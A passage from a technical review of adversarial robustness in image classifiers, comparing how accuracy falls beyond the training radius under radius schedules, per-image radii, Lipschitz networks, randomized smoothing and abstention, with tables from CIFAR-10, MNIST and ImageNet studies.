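The same example has a second problem. When θ passes through zero, the attacker's best move jumps from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and the slope of the loss jumps with it, from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The size of the jump is exactly ε. For a general smooth model, Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind on how much the gradient can differ between two settings of the weights:

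$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le C_1\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon C_2$$

Here $L_\varepsilon$ is the loss under attack, and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. As the two weight settings approach each other, the first term vanishes but the second remains, because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the best attack. Gradient descent relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over a short step, which may not hold at a large radius.

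The theorem about zero weights doesn't cover deep networks, but deep networks start training with weights close to zero, so Liu and colleagues checked whether they have similar problems. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, networks trained at larger radii had smaller gradients, their weights moved less and their error fell more slowly. Over the last 2,000 updates, gradients were larger at larger radii, and the weights were still fluctuating when training ended. Narrow networks could fail to train at large radii. If every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it produce a constant.

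On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues could not get the training loss to fall at radii above about 0.35 when they started from random weights, and changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. The loss did fall when they started from a network already robust at 0.3, but not when they started from an ordinarily trained one, so robustness at a smaller radius seems to be what helped, not just the ability to recognise digits.

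To see why, they computed the attacked loss at points on a straight line between the starting and final weights. When training started from random weights, the loss along this line was bowl-shaped at small radii but not at larger ones. When it started from the robust weights, the loss was close to bowl-shaped even at the larger radius. One line through such a high-dimensional space is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found by other means.

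Both groups also tried raising the radius during training. Shaeiri and colleagues increased it by 0.01 per pass through MNIST and reached 91% accuracy at radius 0.4, one percentage point better than with the two-stage version. On CIFAR-10, none of their gradual schedules worked well. The two-stage approach did better, but jumping from 8/255 to 32/255 cut clean accuracy from 87% to 33% while raising accuracy at 32/255 from 1% to 16%.

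Liu and colleagues raise the radius from zero to its target along a straight line or a cosine curve, then hold it there. On MNIST at 0.4, the cosine schedule raised accuracy under Square, an attack that uses random search and no gradients, from 80.4% with a constant radius to 83.2%. It also raised clean accuracy by half a point and worked over a wider range of learning rates. Their constant-radius network trained successfully at 0.4, while Shaeiri and colleagues' did not, so failure at that radius probably depends on settings.

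On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the linear schedule raised the 18-layer network's accuracy under the strongest attack tried from 42.7% to 44.3%, with clean accuracy unchanged. For VGG, an older design, nearly all the gain was in clean accuracy, which rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. These gains involved no trade-off between small and large perturbations up to the target radius, and Liu and colleagues did not test beyond it.

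Their MNIST results also suggest some caution about high accuracies at large radii. The constant-radius network scored 91.4% against the PGD attack it had trained on, 11 points more than against Square. Higher accuracy against a gradient-based attack than a gradient-free one is a sign of masked gradients, which mislead the attack and make the network look more robust than it is. Shaeiri and colleagues' 90% at 0.4 held up in their own gradient-free tests, but those used an earlier method than Square. Their network trained at 0.5 clearly had masked gradients, since its accuracy dropped to between 14% and 20% when they ran 2,000 PGD steps along the raw gradient.

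### Images that no longer match their labels

A good schedule cannot help when an attack changes what an image shows. Addepalli and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 frog that partly resembles a deer after an attack of 16/255. Standard adversarial training still trains the network to label this image "frog" with full confidence, while also training it to label real deer "deer", including some that look much like the altered frog. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this conflict.

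Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, tries to match the answers of an "oracle", meaning a person looking at the altered image. Nobody can label every attacked image during training, so the method uses substitutes. With a maximum radius of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training the radius is 4/255. It then rises in a straight line and reaches 16/255 at the end.
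2. While the radius is below 12/255, which is the first three quarters of training, the method treats all attacked images as still showing the original object. It trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to make the same prediction on the attacked one.
3. Above 12/255, every other batch uses attacks that should leave the object recognisable. The attack raises the classification loss and, at the same time, keeps down a learned measure of visual difference called LPIPS. The network again has to make the same prediction as on the clean image.
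4. The remaining batches allow for a changed label. The method runs an attack at a larger radius, such as 24/255, and scales the result back to the current one. The training target is then a blend of the network's predictions on the clean image and on the 24/255 version.

Suppose the network predicts 90% frog and 5% deer for a clean image of a frog, and 20% frog and 75% deer for the version perturbed at 24/255. If the clean prediction has a weight of 0.8 in the blend, the target for the 16/255 image is 76% frog and 19% deer. Training on such targets may make the network less sure of "frog" as the image moves towards a deer.

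The method's weak point is its assumption that the network's own prediction at 24/255 roughly matches what people would see. Attacks on robust networks do tend to make images resemble the new class, but no one labelled these images to check the assumption.

The next table compares the method with standard training. It also includes a version that Addepalli and colleagues ran without the LPIPS term or the blended target, but with the rising radius and the rest of the recipe. Of the two columns at 16/255, the first is for GAMA and the second for Square.

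| Training | Clean | 8/255, GAMA | 16/255, GAMA | 16/255, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| Oracle-aligned, both label parts removed | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Oracle-aligned, complete | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

A network trained with ordinary PGD at 16/255 still has the highest accuracy at that radius. It leads the oracle-aligned network by 4 points under GAMA, but trails it by 15 on clean images and 5 at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues object to using GAMA at 16/255, because a gradient attack on a robust network at that radius may change what the picture shows, and a network should not get credit for keeping the original label when it does. They prefer gradient-free attacks, which tend to leave the object recognisable. Under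 Square, one such attack, the lead shrinks to about one point. That fits their argument, but Square is also a weaker attack, which could also explain the smaller gap.

The oracle-aligned network has nearly the same clean accuracy as AWP, the best of the earlier methods trained at 8/255, and is 1.3 points more accurate at 8/255 and 3.1 points more accurate at 16/255. Its accuracy therefore falls somewhat less between the two radii. The same happened with a larger network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255.

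The parts of the method that deal with changed labels contribute less to robustness at large radii than the method's name suggests. Removing them raises accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points under GAMA, but lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and accuracy at 8/255 by about 1 point. Most of the extra robustness at large radii must then come from the rest of the recipe, probably in good part from the gradual schedule.

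Images also differ in how much they can change before they show something else, so a single radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. Addepalli and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test images into ten groups by contrast and attacked them at 24/255. Their method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast, which makes sense if low-contrast images lose their original content at smaller perturbations.

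### Training slightly past the test radius

A network meant to be robust at 8/255 can be trained at a slightly larger radius. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255 and tested all of them at 8/255 with a strong combination of attacks. Robust accuracy was 50.8%, 51.7% and 51.8%, respectively. Repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 0.2 points, so the gain of one point is probably real. Clean accuracy fell by one to three points, but it also varied by more than a point between runs.

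With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the gain in robust accuracy shrank to 0.4 points, hardly more than the variation between runs. TRADES did not benefit from a larger radius. Gowal and colleagues suggest this is because TRADES already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy, so a slightly larger radius would just be another way to adjust it.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, covered a much wider range. They trained 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks at every whole step from 1/255 to 12/255 and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at several radii. Three of the networks show the pattern:

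| Test radius | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| 2/255 | 79.1% | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| 4/255 | 65.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| 6/255 | 50.3% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| 8/255 | 36.2% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| 10/255 | 24.4% | 39.6% | 45.7% |
| 12/255 | 15.5% | 31.2% | 39.3% |

In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, the best training radius was well above the test radius, although they describe it as only slightly larger. For test radii of 2/255 and 4/255, the best networks were trained at twice the test radius. For 8/255, the best network was trained at 12/255, the largest radius they tried, so the optimum could be higher. A wider network did best when trained at 10/255. The exact training radius matters little near the optimum. At a test radius of 6/255, all the networks trained between 8/255 and 12/255 were within about half a point of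 each other.

One plausible reason that training at a larger radius helps is that networks are less robust on new images than on their training images, and the larger radius leaves a margin for that drop. Gowal and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks with more data, which is consistent with this explanation, though they did not test it.

Training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly here, by about one point. That is partly because the baseline is low. Sridhar and colleagues' network without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 85.6%, while others report about 94% for the same design. The loss is easier to see under small perturbations. At a test radius of 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 is nearly 6 points less accurate than the one trained at 8/255. On photographs with ordinary defects such as noise or fog, it averages 69.4%, compared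 with 75.5% for the network trained at 8/255.

The curve also bends less at the training radius when that radius is larger. The networks trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 have slope ratios of 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0, so at small training radii, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls noticeably faster past the radius than before it. To check whether training causes the bend, one can compare the accuracy lost on either side of 2/255 in networks trained at other radii. The loss above 2/255 is 1.5 times the loss below it for the network trained at 4/255, and the two are about equal for the one trained at 8/255. The bend at 2/255 is sharpest in the network trained at that radius, but even that network keeps 72% of its robust accuracy when the radius doubles.

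### A radius that grows within each attack

Wong and colleagues proposed a method designed specifically to address the cliff. The radius grows during each attack on an image, rather than over the course of training as in the schedules above. On MNIST, the attack begins at a radius of 0.1 and multiplies it by 1.4 every five steps. It stops as soon as it fools the network, or after 50 steps, when the radius has reached about 2.1. The network then trains on the attack's final image. On CIFAR-10, the radius starts at 0.01, grows by a factor of 1.5 and ends at about 0.38.

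Training therefore uses small perturbations for images that are difficult for the network and large ones for easy images. Wong and colleagues argue that this extends robustness beyond any single threshold without training the network on examples it cannot learn.

In the brightness-based measure, a radius of 0.1 means moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. Under attacks of that size on CIFAR-10, the network was 76% accurate and an ordinary network 3%. Its clean accuracy was 80.7%, 14 points lower than the ordinary network's. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above zero even at the largest radius tested.

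Growing the radius is a sensible idea, but these results are not evidence that it helped. Wong and colleagues did not train a network at a fixed radius for comparison, so the whole improvement could come from adversarial training itself. They also did not repeat the experiment in ℓ∞, where the MNIST cliff is best documented.

### A separate radius for every image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a radius for each training image and adjust it on every pass through the data. They begin with about ten passes at a common radius, since an untrained network fails on everything and the stored radii would otherwise shrink at once. After that, with γ as a small fixed step, the rule for an image with radius $\varepsilon_i$ is:

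- if the network still classifies the image correctly under an attack of size $\varepsilon_i+\gamma$, the radius moves up towards that value,
- if it fails there but withstands an attack of size $\varepsilon_i$, the radius stays put,
- if it fails at $\varepsilon_i$ too, the radius moves down towards $\varepsilon_i-\gamma$.

The new radius is an average of the old radius and the proposed one, so a single lucky attack has limited effect. If the network misclassifies a clean image, it trains on that image without an attack. The resulting radii look reasonable, because images with small radii are often ambiguous, and an attack of 16/255 can make them look like a different class.

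On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an 18-layer network trained this way had 87.3% clean accuracy and 41.2% robust accuracy, compared with 83.2% and 42.4% for fixed-radius training. A larger network gained more than 4 points on clean images and almost 2 under attack. Balaji and colleagues also trained fixed-radius networks at each radius from 1/255 to 8/255. Their method had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these, so a smaller average radius does not fully explain the improvement. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the 18-layer network gained 9 points on clean images and lost 3 under attack at 8/255.

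On ImageNet they tested further out, comparing a 50-layer network with one trained at a fixed 16/255:

| Test radius | Fixed radius of 16/255 | Per-image radii |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

These accuracies are much higher than MadryLab's because the attacker had the harder task of making the network output one particular wrong class, chosen at random. The comparison between the columns is still fair. Compared with a fixed radius, per-image radii raise accuracy by nearly 12 points on clean images and lower it by 13 points at 16/255, with the curves crossing between 8/255 and 12/255. Training at a larger radius has the opposite effect, favoring large perturbations over small ones. Accuracy also falls faster with per-image radii, where the network keeps 42% of its 8/255 accuracy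 at 16/255, compared with 73% for the fixed-radius network.

On ImageNet, giving larger training radii to images farther from the decision boundary made the fall in accuracy at large test radii worse. Presumably many images ended up with training radii well below 16/255. A fixed-radius network with the same clean accuracy would be a better baseline, since it would separate the effect of per-image radii from that of a lower average radius, as the CIFAR-10 comparison did. For CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues report from a plot that their method beats fixed-radius training at the larger test radii, but that baseline was trained at 8/255, half the ImageNet radius.

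### Training at the decision boundary

In *MMA Training*, Ding and colleagues set each image's radius to its current fooling distance, which they call its margin. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d(x_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

For images the network classifies correctly, the objective rewards a larger fooling distance $d(x_i)$, up to a cap $d_{\max}$. For misclassified images, it uses an ordinary classification loss. The parameter β sets the balance between the two parts.

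A fooling distance is found by a search, so it is not obvious how to adjust the weights to increase it. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation increases this distance, provided the step size is suitable. This guarantee is stronger than the bounds they prove for fixed-radius training.

In practice, the method runs PGD at an initial radius to get a direction. If the attack fails, it searches further along that direction until the prediction flips, and if the attack succeeds, it searches back towards the original image. It then trains on the point where the prediction flips. The distance to this point only approximates the length of the shortest successful perturbation, because the prediction might flip sooner in a different direction.

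Balaji and colleagues adjust a stored radius by a small step per pass, whereas Ding and colleagues measure the distance afresh each time. Ding and colleagues report higher robust accuracy, averaged over a range of radii, than fixed-radius training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks also match the best fixed-radius network for each setting without first having to find the right radius, and are much less sensitive to the choice of $d_{\max}$ than ordinary adversarial training is to its radius.

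An average over radii does not show where on the curve the gain lies, and the objective does not favor any part of the curve. Increasing one image's fooling distance from 2 to 4 lowers the first sum by exactly as much as increasing another's from 10 to 12, as long as the cap is at least 12. The method can therefore raise the curve at small radii, large radii or both, depending on which images' fooling distances are easiest to increase.

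The cap also brings back a version of the original problem. Once an image's distance to the boundary exceeds $d_{\max}$, the image drops out of the training loss, so training no longer pushes the boundary away from it. Hard images would still have varied distances, but the distances of easy images could cluster just above $d_{\max}$. On a dataset like MNIST, where most images are easy, the cap might only move the sharp drop in accuracy from the training radius to $d_{\max}$. Measuring accuracy at closely spaced radii around $d_{\max}$ would show whether this happens.

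## Models whose accuracy falls gradually

The methods so far all adjust the radius used in adversarial training, but other models work differently. Some compare an image with pictures they generate, some limit how fast their scores can change, some average their predictions over random noise, and some give no prediction when their confidence is low. Their robustness curves often fall more gently, but a gentle slope alone doesn't make a model good, since a classifier that ignores its input has a flat curve.

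### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier built from ten generative models, one per digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short list of numbers called a latent code. To classify a picture, the classifier searches each model for the code whose generated image fits the picture best, then chooses the digit with the best fit. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. An autoencoder normally has a second network that estimates the code directly, but an attacker could fool that network, so the classifier uses it only in training.

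The score for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\right]+C$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the model for class $c$ generates from code $z$, $K(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes, and σ and $C$ are constants. The squared distance comes from assuming that real images differ from generated ones by Gaussian noise. If an attacker changes the picture by an ℓ2 size of ε, its distance to any generated image changes by at most ε. The score therefore can't jump, as the scores of an ordinary network can.

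This gives a lower bound on the fooling distance. Let $d_y$ be the distance from the picture to the closest image that the correct class can generate, and $d_c$ the same distance for the nearest rival class. An attack of size ε can raise the first to at most $d_y+\varepsilon$ and lower the second to no less than $d_c-\varepsilon$. Ignoring the penalty $K$, the answer stays correct as long as

$$\varepsilon<\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}$$

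If a picture of a 7 is at distance 2 from the best generated 7 and distance 5 from the best generated 1, no change smaller than 1.5 can make the model classify it as a 1. With the penalty included, the bound averages 0.69 over the MNIST test set. The bound also assumes that the search finds the closest image each class can generate. Schott and colleagues believe it comes very close.

They then attacked this model and a variant of it that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying, as well as an ordinary network and the network Mądry's group trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The median distance in the table is the radius at which accuracy falls to 50%.

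| Model | Clean | Median ℓ2 distance | Accuracy at ℓ2 1.5 | Median ℓ∞ distance | Accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 35% | 0.34 | 88% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 8% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 | 39% | 0.44 | 77% |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, Mądry's network is 11 percentage points more accurate than the rounded variant. Schott and colleagues point out that a radius of 0.35 would have strongly favoured the rounded variant. Accuracy reaches 50% at the median adversarial distance, which is 0.34 for Mądry's network and 0.44 for the rounded variant. Mądry's network therefore falls from 88% to 50% between radii of 0.3 and 0.34, which is another measurement of the MNIST cliff.

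The rounded variant's accuracy also drops sharply, though, because the grey-image bound forces it down from 50% at a radius of 0.44 to about 10% at 0.5. Rounding moves the drop close to the largest radius at which any classifier could work. It also keeps accuracy above 50% at 0.4, where editing by hand can change the correct label of most digits. Unless the attacks missed many errors, the variant must be giving the original label to digits whose correct label has changed.

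The accuracy of the version without rounding collapses even earlier in ℓ∞, from 50% at 0.23 to 8% at 0.3. Its advantage is in ℓ2, where it is 45 points more accurate than Mądry's network at 1.5, with equally good clean accuracy. But its ℓ2 accuracy also falls faster at larger radii, losing about 13 points per unit of radius up to 1.5 and about 38 per unit from there to 2.3. Smoothness limits how fast the model's score for one picture can change, but accuracy can still drop sharply if many pictures have similar fooling distances.

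Mądry's network is also less robust in ℓ2 than it first appeared. Its creators' plot implied a median ℓ2 distance above 5, but Schott and colleagues measured 1.4, mainly because they included an attack that uses only the network's decisions and no gradients. The ℓ2 accuracies that Shaeiri's group measured on MNIST may also be too high, because they used PGD, which relies on gradients.

Attacking analysis by synthesis is difficult too, because the search over codes prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way. The researchers estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack specifically for this model, but they say they can't rule out stronger attacks. The larger obstacle is scaling the model, which classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary test.

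### Training with provable bounds

In 2018, Wong and Kolter proposed a method that works on photographs, at least with small networks. For each training image, it computes a region that is certain to contain every output the network could produce under any change up to the training radius. It then trains the network on the worst output in that region. The region always includes the output of the worst change, which PGD may miss, but it may also include outputs that no real change produces.

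Risse and colleagues compared this method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They took their networks, which have two convolutional and two fully connected layers, from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018). That paper also reports the networks' clean accuracy and their accuracy under attack at the training radius, 2/255. Risse and colleagues report errors at the other three radii of 0.38, 0.68 and 0.92 for adversarial training, and 0.43, 0.57 and 0.73 for provable bounds. The table converts these errors to accuracy.

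| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 (training radius) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 62% | 47.5% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable bounds | 61.1% | 57% | 53.4% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with maximum margin regularisation | 64.6% | 58% | 52.1% | 37% | 16% |

The network trained with provable bounds is 12 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one at the smallest radius and 19 points more accurate at the largest. Their accuracy curves cross between 1/255 and 2/255, so the network trained with provable bounds is ahead at the radius used to train both. The figures at 2/255 come from only the first 1,000 test images, but its lead at 4/255 and 8/255 is too large for the small sample to change which network is ahead.

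The two ratios from the start of the report rank these networks in opposite order. At twice the training radius, the network with provable bounds retains 81% of its robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained network retains 67%. But the network with provable bounds has a slope ratio of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for the other, because it loses so little accuracy inside the radius.

The gain over adversarial training of the same small network is real at these radii, but it is less clear that it required provable bounds. Adversarial training at 4/255 or 8/255 might have tilted the curve in the same way, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained like that. The gain also looks modest beside the results of a larger network. The 18-layer network that Sridhar's group adversarially trained at 4/255 is more accurate on clean images and at both 4/255 and 8/255.

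The robustness of adversarially trained networks is hard to prove. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* combined two verification methods and proved that the bound-trained network was correct on 52.0% of images under every change up to 2/255, just below the 53.4% that survived attack. For the adversarially trained network, 47.5% of images survived attack but only 11.5% were proven correct, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two numbers.

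### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Some networks have this kind of proof built into their design. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its list of class scores $F(x)$ never moves more than $L$ times as far as the image does:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The margin $M(x)$ is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. When the scores move a Euclidean distance $s$, the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, which happens if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. The prediction therefore can't change within

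$$c(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This is a certified radius, and computing it takes a single run of the network. It guarantees that the answer won't change within that radius, but the answer can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that are correctly classified and certified at the given radius.

Ordinary convolutional networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the usual estimate of it is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains how to keep the constant at 1. The constants of successive layers multiply, so it is enough that no layer stretches distances. A layer that multiplies by a matrix meets this condition if none of the matrix's singular values exceeds 1. Designers often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly.

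The size of a margin indicates little about robustness without a limit on how fast the margin can shrink. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the image's margin is 10.2 but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. In a network with Lipschitz constant 1, a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify a radius of 0.24 on the same image.

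A Lipschitz limit doesn't by itself produce a gentle robustness curve, because the curve depends on how margins vary from image to image. One common loss for these networks is

$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon-M(x)\}$$

where $M(x)$ now measures the correct class's lead over its best rival. The loss is zero once the margin is large enough to certify the target radius ε. It gives no reward for going further, so margins could pile up just past the target. Other losses keep rewarding larger margins. Brau and colleagues describe one with an adjustable "temperature", where higher settings raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy more.

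Certified curves should also be read differently from the attack-based curves in earlier sections. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certified curve may therefore fall because the proof gets weaker, even where the network's true robust accuracy does not fall.

The guarantee also depends on the program computing it correctly. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found flaws in the reference code of one well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificate allowed. A more general risk is that a standard method of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives too small a constant,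 and dividing by that constant makes the certified radius too large.

### When a gentle curve is a real gain

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give certified ℓ2 accuracies on CIFAR-10 for many Lipschitz networks, including their own, also called LipNeXt. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. AOL is a 2022 design with almost orthogonal layers.

| Network | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | Points lost |
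|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million weights | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 22.6 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 35.6 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.7 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million, extra generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% | 33.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | 36.9 |

AOL's accuracy falls most gradually, by about 7.5 points at each step. Hu and colleagues object that this comes with much lower accuracy at the smaller radii, and the figures support their objection. Compared with the 64-million-weight LipNeXt, AOL is 3 points more accurate at radius 0.42 but 10 points less accurate on clean images, 7 at 0.14 and 3 at 0.28. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for someone who expects large perturbations, but most of the difference in slope comes from AOL's lower accuracy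 on clean images.

Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights without adding data raises its clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers its accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6 points.

Extra training data raises accuracy at every measured radius and makes it fall more gradually. When Hu and colleagues trained the 256-million-weight network with additional images from a generative model, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on clean images, 6.0 at radius 0.14, 9.2 at 0.28 and 11.6 at 0.42. This fits the theory from Schmidt's group that robust classification requires more data than ordinary classification. The benefit of each additional image shrinks as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

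The largest network in the table is more accurate than AOL at all four radii, even though its accuracy falls 14 points more from the smallest radius to the largest. Choosing between the two by slope would therefore mean picking the less accurate one.

On ImageNet, training for a large radius still greatly reduces accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained one network with two billion weights for a radius of 0.14 and another for a radius of 1. The first has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 0.14, while the second has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at 1. They set the maximum training radius at 1.5 times the test radius for both, so training past the radius of interest seems to help even with certification.

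These designs also leave out attention, the central operation in most language models and many recent image models, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Averaging predictions over noise

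Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier, including one with attention. It makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

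Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a 60% vote certifies a radius of 0.13, a 90% vote 0.64 and a 99% vote 1.16.

Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the vote can change only slightly for any underlying classifier, however erratic. Brau and colleagues show that this is a form of Lipschitz limit, in which $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

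The method estimates a lower bound on $p$ from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the certified curve therefore has to reach zero by 0.95, even if the classifier is robust much further out. A sharp drop at that point would be a result of the sampling.

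More noise extends the curve to larger radii but hides more of the image, so fewer images are classified correctly at small radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev argue in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that no single noise level works well at both small and large radii, because the best level varies greatly from image to image. Their method uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify the image.

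An attacker could try to change the chosen σ instead of the label. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ stays constant within the certified region. They therefore certify both the choice of σ and the label, and report the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier per-image methods. Classification took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. Per-image noise improves accuracy at large radii because the method picks the σ that gives each image the largest certified radius. The per-image training radii in the previous section instead made the ImageNet curve fall faster.

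Published smoothing results can look more gradual than any single model is. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists certified ℓ1 accuracies on CIFAR-10 for several earlier methods:

| Noise and training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, trained with noise | 60.4% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Uniform noise, trained with noise | 69.8% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 43.7% | 31.9% | 29.2% |
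| Uniform noise, trained without noise | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

Uniform noise gives much higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise, and the accuracy falls more gradually as the radius grows. The last row rises from 9.2% at radius 1.5 to 10.6% at radius 2.0, which can't happen if one model is certified on one set of images. The entries probably come from different noise levels, with the best one chosen at each radius. If so, the 69.8% and the 29.2% belong to different models, and nobody could deploy a single classifier that achieves both. The last row also shows that the underlying network must be trained to handle noise, since without that training smoothing does no better than guessing.

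On MNIST, smoothing can certify large radii with high accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. It uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise from each noisy copy of an image, then classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. By comparison, the accuracy of Mądry's network under attack had fallen to 50% at a radius of 1.4.

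### Declining to answer

A classifier can also avoid mistakes by refusing to answer when it isn't confident. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that standard adversarial training fails beyond the training radius because it trains the model to be highly confident in the correct label everywhere within that radius. That confidence can't extend to every distance, since the image eventually belongs to another class, whereas low confidence is a sensible default for any unfamiliar image.

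Their method therefore trains the network to become less sure as the attack grows. In each batch, half the images are clean and keep their labels. The others carry an attack δ that raises the network's confidence in a wrong label as far as possible. The training target for those is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

$$\lambda(\delta)=\left(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

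With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 41% at a tenth of the training radius and practically 10% from half the radius onwards. After training, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepts 99% of the clean images the network classifies correctly, and the system rejects any input with confidence below it.

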